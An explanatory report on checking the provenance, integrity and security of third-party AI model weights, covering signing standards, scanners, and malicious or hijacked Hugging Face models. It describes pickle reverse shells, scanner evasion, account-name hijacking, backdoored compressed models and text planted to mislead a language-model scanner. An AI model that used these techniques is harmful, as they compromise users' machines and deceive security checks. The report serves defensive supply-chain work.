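# Provenance, Integrity and Security Audit Requirements for Third-Party AI Model Weights

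## What can be checked about a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has those files can run the model, change it and pass it on. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these files for download, with or without the training data and code. Companies and public bodies now build products on such models, often using copies that someone else has altered. Laws, technical standards and procurement rules have begun to address where the weights came from, whether anyone tampered with the file, who examined it and who is responsible for harm the model causes. How much of this an organisation can find out depends on what the file contains and how the organisation received it.

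### The file and its route to the user

A weights file has a simple structure. Safetensors, for example, is a format designed by Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models. A Safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. According to the format description on docs.rs, the header lists named arrays of numbers with their type, shape and position, and the numbers follow it. An array of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns holds about a million numbers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model with 1.61 billion, which would fill about 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each.

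The developer trains the model and uploads its weights to a hub such as Hugging Face. A modifier downloads and changes the model, perhaps by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower data), merging it with another model, or quantizing it (storing each number in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper machines). The modifier uploads the result under its own name. An integrator builds a product around the modified copy, and a deployer puts the product to use.

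The modifying step can repeat many times. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were compressed ones. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found that the typical fine-tuning chain has at most two generations, though the longest had forty. It also found that 42.8% of the models that others had built on were themselves fine-tuned from earlier models.

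Users may well download a model from someone other than its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads from Hugging Face and found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of them in the most recent year. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no stated affiliation rose from about 17% to 39%. Downloads are only a proxy for use.

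Downloading a model's weights creates almost no relationship between the user and the supplier. The user accepts a licence, if there is one, but nobody upstream learns how the weights will be used or has to tell the user about faults found later. The provider of a closed model runs the system and usually supplies filters and monitoring. Open weights often come as files alone, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, which reports on a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA.

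### An invented example: the water-network assistant

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model that took 6×10^24 arithmetic operations to train. A user with no connection to the developer fine-tunes the model, using another 10^21 operations, then compresses the result and uploads it. A firm downloads this copy and uses it to build an assistant that advises water network operators on which alarms matter, what probably caused them and what to do next. The firm sells the assistant to several European utilities and a US agency.

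The firm is the integrator, and the utilities and the agency are the deployers. The deployers have contracts with the firm, but neither they nor the firm has a contract with the account's owner or with the original developer, who may not know the altered copy exists.

The operation counts matter because the EU's AI Act uses training computation as one of its criteria. Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), which took roughly 4×10^21 operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The example's base model took about 1,500 times as much computation. Its fine-tuning took a quarter as much as Donaghy and colleagues' model, or one six-thousandth of the base model's computation.

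### Four questions that need four checks

"Integrity" and "security" cover four separate questions about a third-party model, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. Rules on these models often require "integrity" or "security" as though a single test could establish it.

| Question | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file its publisher released? | Hash or signature | Whether the publisher's own file was sound |
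| Who made it, and from what? | Provenance record or lineage test | Whether the record is true; what else went into the model |
| Does loading it run harmful code? | File scan | Code shipped beside the weights; everything the model does once it runs |
| Does the model behave as claimed? | Behavioural test | Every input that nobody tried |

### Whether the file is the published one

A hash function reads a file of any length and computes a short value from it. A toy version starts from zero and, for each byte in turn, multiplies the running value by 31, adds the byte, and keeps only the last three digits. For a file containing the four bytes 52, 17, 200 and 9, the running value goes 52, 629, 699, 678, so the hash is 678. If the second byte changes from 17 to 18, the running value goes 52, 630, 730, 639, so the hash is 639. A user who knows that the publisher's file hashes to 678 can tell that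 this file is different without having the original.

An attacker can easily defeat the toy hash by also changing the last byte from 9 to 48, which returns the value to 678. SHA-256, a hash function widely used for model files, has 2^256 possible values compared with the toy's thousand, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file that has the same hash as a given file.

In practice, the weak point is the source of the reference hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, anyone who takes over the account can replace both. A digital signature helps because it ties the hash to a key that only the publisher should hold, provided the user knows whose key to expect.

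The water firm has a worse problem because it can confirm only that it holds the file the account uploaded. If the original developer signed the weights, that signature covers the original file, and fine-tuning and compression have since changed the bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest compressor can validly sign a file with a hidden backdoor, so the account's own signature would not show that the file is clean. Connecting the compressed copy to the signed original would require repeating the same compression steps on the original and checking whether the hashes match.

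Liu and Tsai measured how often an outsider could do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers, and could assess 198. None contained everything Liu and Tsai's protocol requires. The full-precision weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148, but all 198 lacked a full record of the software build used for compression, including details such as the compiler and its floating-point settings.

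The score of 0 out of 198 partly reflects the format as well as the publishers, since GGUF has no field for that information. The files can still be checked. For four repositories whose cards disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing build setting and, where necessary, the exact recipe (which part of the model gets which precision). Seven of the eight rebuilt files were then bit-for-bit identical to the published ones on one common type of processor. At least for recent releases, most of the gap is a few details that publishers could easily record.

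The firm still might not be able to check its copy this way. The copy descends from a fine-tuned version, and if the account never published that version uncompressed, the firm has no file on which to repeat the compression. Scovetta (2026) introduced the joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the paper advises organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

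### Who made it, and from what

Hugging Face records a fine-tuned model's lineage mostly through a tag that names its parent, which the uploader normally adds. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these tags, so a missing or incorrect tag makes a tree wrong. Only 67% of the models had a model card, the page that describes a model's origin and use. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

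In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that the producer write down the datasets, code, software versions and settings of a training run, sign the statement and bind it to the hash of the resulting file. Nobody could then attach the statement to a different file, but it would still be the producer's own account and could be false. Tan and colleagues also expect signed records to be missing often, in which case their proposed gate would hold back a file with too little evidence behind it. The paper describes the design and a plan for evaluating it, but reports no trial results.

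A lineage test compares the model itself with a suspected ancestor. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* studies whether such relationships stay detectable after further training and release by another publisher. It uses NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen families, and public documents already list Qwen weights in the ancestry of some Nemotron releases. Even a confirmed parent is only part of a model's provenance. Cisco also lists ingredients that a release label may not reveal, including synthetic training data and larger "teacher" models from other organisations.

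A stronger check for ordinary software is to rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the distributed copy. Liu and Tsai cite continuous tests in which over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, reproduce exactly. The equivalent for a model would be to repeat the training run, but that seldom yields the same file, even with the same data and recipe.

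The reason is that computers store most fractions approximately and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, suppose 1,000, 4 and 4 are added, and each result is rounded to three significant figures. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a graphics processor splits each one across thousands of parallel lanes, and that different hardware combines the pieces in different orders. Random numbers and the order of the training data can also vary from one machine or cluster to another.

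How much two runs differ is less settled. Donaghy and colleagues describe slightly different weights, whereas *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the starting parameters leads to a vastly different final model. Either difference would produce a mismatch in a hash comparison.

Donaghy and colleagues built an unusual model, Open-1B, whose training can be replayed exactly. They fixed the order of every sum and of the training data, and published the data, the code and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on a consumer graphics card or an ordinary processor and check the result bit for bit. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. The full run has 80,957 steps, too many for one such machine, so the plan is for many auditors to certify a few steps each. A successful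 replay proves that the declared data and recipe produced these weights, but not that the data were good.

Larger developers have made some progress in this direction. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese open-weight model, as deterministic from end to end. But Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result on the same machine and set-up, from reproducibility on different hardware. An outsider would also need the training data to repeat the training. The water firm could not repeat a run of 6×10^24 operations even if the developer had published everything.

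### Whether loading it runs harmful code

A model file in pickle, an older format still in circulation, can run arbitrary code as soon as a program opens it, and attackers have exploited this. The safetensors format was designed to prevent such attacks. It holds only numerical data and a simple header, so loading it cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. For other formats, scanners look for embedded instructions.

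Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warn against treating a hub's own scans as a guarantee of safety. Tan and colleagues note that hubs mix weights with code, such as custom layers, converters and loading scripts. The water firm could therefore choose a harmless weights file but run a malicious script from the same folder.

### Whether the model behaves as claimed

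An auditor can search source code for the line that decides when to suppress an alarm, but cannot read a model's weights for intent in this way. The header of a weights file gives each array's name and shape, and the rest of the file is millions of numbers without comments or conditions. A tendency to play down low-pressure alarms from one pumping station would probably be spread across many of these numbers, which would look no different from the others.

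The remaining check is to run the model and observe its behaviour. The firm might replay a few years of past alarms and compare the assistant's advice with what engineers found. Shared test suites cover general risks. One example is Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA developed with Microsoft and other partners and launched on 1 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public index built on the same list of risks tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

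Such tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, and the choice of sample matters a good deal for an altered copy. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. The firm's copy has undergone two of these three changes. It could match the engineers on every past alarm and still answer dangerous requests that the original model would have refused. The test would also miss a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase unless that phrase appeared in the alarm logs.

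## Malicious and hijacked models on Hugging Face

The best-documented attacks through Hugging Face targeted the computer that loaded the model. The attackers needed someone to open a file or run a script that came with the model, but the model did not have to give any particular answer, or even work.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving an object from a running program and rebuilding it later. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is in effect a short program. Python follows its instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where each new item goes on top. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that create a number or add an item to a list. The danger comes from combining an instruction that fetches a function by name with one that calls that function with whatever arguments are on the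 stack.

A benign file might load a function that rebuilds an array, put the array's contents on the stack and call the function. A malicious file follows the same steps, but loads a function that runs operating-system commands and gives it a command instead of an array. Python processes both files the same way, and the command runs before the user gives the model any input. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about this attack back to 2011.

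A safetensors file cannot do this because the format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function.

People who need pickle can use a restricted loader. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, has one that permits only the functions on a fixed list. This loader has been the default since version 2.6, but it blocks some harmless models too. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (the folders in which a hub keeps a model's files) and found that 219 of them (15.4%) held at least one model the loader could not open. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries switch the restricted loader off so that their models still load. One is flair, a text-analysis library whose model for finding names in English text has over a million downloads.

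### What a safe weights file leaves open

A safetensors file can still come with code, which many recent models need to run. If a research group invents a new way of arranging a model's layers, existing software can't run the model, so the group publishes Python code with the weights. When the user turns on a setting, called `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's library, the library downloads that code and runs it with the user's own privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. The study found that safeguards varied between hubs and that developers were often confused about what running such code involves.

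Model repositories can contain pickle files alongside safetensors ones. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned copies of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that contained an extra pickle file recording the training settings, although the developers had released the original models as safetensors. The water firm's model is also a fine-tuned copy, so its folder could well contain such a file.

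An organisation can convert a pickle model itself, but the converter has to read the pickle file first, so it should run on an isolated machine. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, demonstrated a way to compromise safetensors using a malicious PyTorch model. Conversion can also go wrong without an attack. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), developers' complaints included frequent errors and doubts about whether the converted model still matched the original, which is a reason to retest it. No file format protects against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

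### How much pickle remains

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained pickle files. By their count, 21% of models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

In a more recent sample, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 downloads a month.

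The 45% and 9% figures, from little more than a year apart, are not directly comparable because Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of every age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. The earlier count also went by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues checked files that had no hub scan result and excluded 580 that turned out not to need pickle. The figures do suggest that popular new models use pickle much less than popular old ones, which people continue to download. Some of the new pickle files are also widely downloaded. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all published some, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

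### About a hundred models that ran code

In February 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. JFrog, which sells scanning software, said the count excluded false alarms. But it also said that most "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers or bounty hunters showing that they could run code, for instance by opening the calculator. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the roughly 100 models were meant to do harm.

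The model that JFrog analysed most closely contained a reverse shell, which would have given a stranger a command line on the machine that loaded the model. It connected to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog found the same payload, with a different address, in a model whose page told people not to download it. JFrog therefore suspected that researchers were behind the models, though it objected to anyone publishing a working attack. JFrog also connected a decoy machine with fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody typed a command during the day the connection lasted.

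JFrog gave no upload dates, so the length of exposure is unknown. It documented no theft or damage, but took user complaints about a related model as a sign that some people had loaded it. Hugging Face blocked that model after several reports. Accepting only safetensors files would have stopped this payload, as would PyTorch's restricted loader.

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a larger JFrog count, in which 400 of more than a million models, or less than 0.04%, contained malicious code. Trend Micro also sells security products.

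### Files that the hub's scanner missed

In January 2025, ReversingLabs, which also sells scanning tools, reported two malicious models that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe, and named the technique nullifAI. Hugging Face checks pickle files with PickleScan, an open-source tool that searches for functions on a list of dangerous ones. PickleScan probably missed the two models because of their unusual packaging. The files were also malformed, and ReversingLabs tested the effect of this with a harmless payload of its own. PickleScan reported an error in the test file but no dangerous function. Python still ran the payload, because it executes each instruction as it reads it and the payload came before the error.

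Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report on 20 January and changed the scanner to handle broken files. It is unclear how long the models had been online before that. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method and named no victims. PyTorch's ordinary loading function could not open them as uploaded, which makes widespread harm less likely. An organisation could have kept them out by refusing pickle files or by holding back every file its scanner could not fully read.

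Malicious files could still evade detection after the repair. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Hugging Face did not detect a malicious file the company had uploaded to a test repository. Trail of Bits makes a rival scanner and had an interest in that result, but Kellas and colleagues, most of them university researchers, also built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

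### Names that change hands

An attacker can also take over the name under which people download a model, as Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described in 2025. Software usually requests a model from Hugging Face by account name and model name. When an owner deletes an account, someone else can register the account name, upload a different model under the old model name and wait for programs to download it.

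Models that have moved to a new account are also vulnerable. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and their owners may never notice the move. If the original owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the stranger's model. SC Media pointed out that this swap is less likely to arouse suspicion because the model stays available throughout.

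Unit 42 hijacked Hugging Face models offered in the catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each test, it found a listed model whose account no longer existed, registered the abandoned name, and uploaded a replacement containing a reverse shell. Both services deployed the replacement, which gave Unit 42 access to the machines running it. The access on Google's service was to a container with limited reach, while on Microsoft's it provided a first foothold in the customer's cloud environment. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

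This was a standing weakness, so it has no clear start or end. Unit 42 reported it to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. Unit 42 still considered the risk open when it published its findings. It described its own demonstrations but no attacks by anyone else.

The simplest remedy is to request a specific version of the model by its identifier. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a version-control system that computes each version's identifier from its contents, so a new account owner cannot put different files behind the old identifier. An organisation can also keep its own copy, and checking a signature against the original publisher's key would expose the swap. Insisting on safetensors would help less, because it would stop the replacement from running code while loading but would not prevent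 the swap. The water firm's assistant could still start giving different advice about the same alarms.

### The fake OpenAI release

On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script only appeared to load a model, and on Windows machines it downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

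The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeated these figures along with HiddenLayer's warning that they were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names matching one of two auto-generated patterns. Nobody has published a count of the people who ran the script, and it can't be estimated from the download figure.

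Hugging Face removed the repository, but the campaign had begun earlier. On 24 April, another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script. Five of them had GGUF in their names, which made them look like the repackaged, compressed models that many people download from third parties. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it.

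The harmful code was in an ordinary script, so a pickle scan or a safer weights format would have made no difference. Users would have avoided the code by downloading the model from OpenAI's own account.

Loading unfamiliar models on a machine that cannot open connections to the internet would have limited the harm from the payloads analysed in all four incidents. The reverse shells had to connect to an outside machine, and the fake OpenAI script had to download its malware. Tan and colleagues include controlled network access among the default restrictions in their proposed gate.

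### How often the scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files in their sample of new, popular repositories. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result. The hub had labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model, and used a common Python function that could also be used in an attack. This suggests that a warning on a popular model is weak evidence of an attack. The sample covers only repositories that were still online, so it cannot show how many malicious files the hub had already caught.

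Two studies have tested scanners on files known to be harmless or malicious. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study by eBay researchers, used artificial files grouped into 65 harmless and 70 malicious cases. The last two columns of the table count only files on which the scanner reached a verdict.

| Scanner | Study | Reached a verdict | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
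|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 81.5% | 100% | 0% |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 100% | 92.3% | 0% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

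ModelScan got a perfect score in the eBay study even though it reached no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious cases. An organisation that treated "no finding" as "clean" would have let all 48 in. PickleScan's 0% miss rate needs similar caution, because a file that a scanner cannot read does not count as a miss. None of the three existing scanners that Qin and colleagues tested, including PickleScan, could scan seven known examples of evasion.

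The false-alarm rates are very high partly because the scanners are strict by design. Fickling permits only a handful of basic functions by default, and ModelAudit warns about anything that could run code, whether or not the file misuses it. For an organisation that wants no executable model files, many of those warnings are correct.

DITTO has the best figures, but Qin and colleagues built both the tool and the benchmark. It simulates loading a file without carrying out the dangerous steps, then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps look like normal reconstruction. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack when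 Qin and colleagues tried this, but they do not rule out that a more sophisticated attempt could succeed.

Restricting a loader to permitted functions is easier than recognising an attack. Kellas and colleagues tested this approach on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked every malicious model, but also 95 harmless ones. Their own tool, PickleBall, works out which functions each software library's models legitimately need. It blocked all 84 malicious models and 51 harmless ones. An attacker might still build an attack from permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such case.

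### Who owes the user a check

Hugging Face scans and labels uploads. In these cases, it removed or blocked the malicious ones after outsiders reported them. At the time JFrog published its findings, the hub did not block downloads of files it had marked unsafe. Hugging Face has chosen to try to make the use of pickle as safe as possible. ReversingLabs reports that the other options it saw were to ban the format or do nothing.

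Hugging Face has some reason to warn users about suspicious files instead of blocking them. If it had blocked every "unsafe" file in Qin and colleagues' sample, it would have blocked 21 harmless files and no malicious ones. A ban on pickle in March 2025 would have removed the only available version of about a fifth of popular models. But a warning leaves the decision to users, who are often poorly equipped to make it. For example, the hub flagged the name-finding model from the flair library as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to review the file's operations and then read flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless.

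The green tick beside a Hugging Face model in Google's catalogue meant only that Google had verified the model could be deployed on its service, though customers, especially paying ones, may see a cloud provider's catalogue as a stronger assurance. Unit 42, which sells security assessments to developers, argues that they must secure their own systems and cannot leave the job to the platforms.

None of these disclosures identifies a duty that Hugging Face owed to people who downloaded a malicious model. The fake OpenAI repository broke the hub's terms of service, which gave Hugging Face grounds to remove it, and HiddenLayer published its own advisory for people who already had the files. Unlike the hub, the water firm has sold its customers a product. If a script from the uploader's folder stole a utility's passwords, the utility would turn to the firm, and the firm might have nobody to turn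 to except the owner of an anonymous account.

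## The OpenSSF standard for signing models

A user who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter, and a similar check would have exposed the models that Unit 42 hijacked. For such checks to become routine, publishers and users need a shared format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released one called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025), written by employees of Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, describes it as suitable for any type of model file and models of any size.

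### From a folder of files to a signature

Publishers usually distribute a model as a folder containing the weights (often split over several files), the settings, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments the model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files that do not belong together. An OMS signature therefore covers the whole folder.

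The signing program computes a hash of every file and writes a manifest listing each file's path and hash. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. It puts the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them into one small file, called a bundle, which the publisher uploads with the unchanged model files.

To verify a model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, computes fresh hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the hashes in the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this on a small IBM model, Granite 3.2. The signed folder passed, but the check failed after Red Hat deleted the settings file, even though the weights had not changed.

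The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, advises publishers in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before release. Users should verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it. They can check only the files they intend to load, which saves time when a folder holds the same model in several formats. This is safe only if no other file in the folder runs. An unsigned script next to correctly signed weights could do what the script in the fake OpenAI repository did, so a careful verifier also rejects files not listed in the manifest.

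A signed file can still contain a backdoor. CoSAI overstates the benefit of signing when it claims that it makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a producer disown a file that someone else altered, but it also links the producer to any faulty file it released.

### What the user must already trust

OMS supports several kinds of key, and each relies on something the user has to know or trust beforehand.

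| Signing method | How the signer is identified | What the user must already trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | A login, for example at GitHub or Google | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and log, and that the account belongs to the publisher |
| Certificate | A private key with a certificate from a public or company authority | The authority, and the publisher's ability to keep the key secret |
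| Plain key pair | A private key alone | That the matching public key is the publisher's, learned through some other channel |

Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, a 2025 case study of Sigstore's usability, the service recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021. A signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, which lets users verify the model even after the certificate expires.

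The log also helps guard against a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name, which Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents as one of the log's purposes. The log only makes such a signature visible, so somebody at the company has to watch for unexpected entries.

With a traditional certificate or a plain key, the publisher has to protect the private key for years. The bundle carries the public key or certificate needed for the check, so an attacker who replaces a model can sign it with a new key and put that key in the bundle. Only a user who has obtained the publisher's key from another source will notice. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models, so anyone who controlled that service could replace both. A user who had saved an earlier copy of the certificate could detect the change.

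Sigstore has a similar weakness. Whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed it with their own account. Users of the OMS verification command must state which identity should have signed the model, and a valid signature offers very little protection unless they name the right one.

### When someone changes the model

The developer's signature does not match an altered copy, so CoSAI says that whoever makes the change must sign the result. For the water firm's assistant, that would be the account that uploaded the copy. Its signature would cover only the uploaded file and would not show which model the account started from or how it changed that model.

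A second kind of signed statement can connect the copy to the original. It uses in-toto, a general format for statements about software. Each statement has a subject, which is a file or folder identified by its hash, and a predicate, which is the signer's claim about it. An OMS manifest is already an in-toto statement. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines another predicate, which describes how something was built. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists this predicate's contents, including the builder's identity, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of all inputs.

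Such a statement can refer to a whole model by its root hash, a single value computed from the manifest's list. Suppose the original model has root hash A, the fine-tuned version B and the compressed version C. The uploader signs one statement that B came from A by fine-tuning on a named dataset, and another that C came from B by compression with named settings. The water firm computes C from its own folder, follows the statements back to A, and checks the original developer's signature on A. The firm then has a record of how its copy was derived from the original, and it knows who claims each step.

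The uploader could still have started from a different model and written A in the statement. CoSAI accepts this risk and has users decide whose claims to believe, then withdraw their trust from anyone whose claim proves false. This works better when the claim comes from a company with a reputation than from an anonymous account. SLSA partly addresses the problem by having an automated build service record what it did, so that the person who benefits from the claim does not write it. An outsider would then have to trust the build service.

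CoSAI arranges these practices in three levels of maturity:

1. The producer signs the model as a sealed object, which establishes its integrity and the signer's identity.
2. Signatures form a chain from a model to the models and other components it depends on.
3. Signed statements also cover how the model was developed, its properties and its compliance status, and software compares them with an organisation's rules before the model runs.

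OMS supports the first level. In September 2025, CoSAI described signed provenance statements as an aim for future releases of the OMS software. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an issue on the project's tracker, ralphbean notes that signatures, SLSA statements and bills of materials could all share one format, and asks how such records should travel with a model from its training to Hugging Face and on to a company's systems. CoSAI expects many chains to have gaps because suppliers further up have signed nothing, and it advises organisations to plan for partial checks. The water firm has such a gap, because the anonymous uploader never made a signed statement and the firm's own signing system, however well run, cannot supply one.

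### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, since March 2025. It signs them just before publication and marks them with a badge. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* does not give the number of signed models, but it shows the badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check that copy against NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature confirms that NVIDIA released this version. Meta has not signed the model.

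Google's security team tried a different arrangement with Kaggle, a Google site for sharing models and datasets. Model authors uploaded files as usual, and Kaggle signed them through Sigstore using the author's Kaggle identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but calls the work a prototype and an experiment, and reports no usage figures.

When the hub signs models, authors have to do almost nothing, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the cryptography. But the signature is then only as reliable as the hub's accounts. Someone who stole an author's password could produce a valid signature. A hub that let strangers register abandoned names, as Hugging Face did in Unit 42's tests, might also sign the new owner's models under the old name.

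It is unclear where Hugging Face and most large open-weight developers stand on OMS in late 2026. In April 2025 Red Hat still listed integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. There seems to be no public count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face.

Older figures cover a different feature, which lets Hugging Face users sign individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million changes made in 2023 and found about 1,240 signed ones. Hugging Face marked 296 of those as verified. The researchers could not find out why the rest failed verification, because Hugging Face does not publish users' keys.

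### What software registries suggest

The best evidence on what makes people sign comes from software package registries. This evidence is indirect because models are larger than most packages and people produce and release them differently. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three other registries for 2023.

| Registry | Policy or tools | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
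| Maven Central (Java) | Signing required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Discouraged, then withdrawn in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Signing requirements seem to determine whether people sign, while good tools seem to determine whether they do it correctly. Highly publicised attacks had no discernible effect on signing rates. Outside Maven Central, a package whose maintainer had signed once was about 40 times as likely as the average package to have later releases signed. The comparison between registries assumes that they are otherwise alike, so it does not prove that their policies caused the differences.

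Automatic signing appears to have made signatures more common since then. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that 40% of the PyPI packages in three samples had at least one release with a Sigstore-based signature. The samples favour packages that release regularly, and Schorlemmer and colleagues' figure of 0.2% counted files rather than packages, but these differences can't explain the whole increase. On npm, the main JavaScript registry, 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones carried signed provenance.

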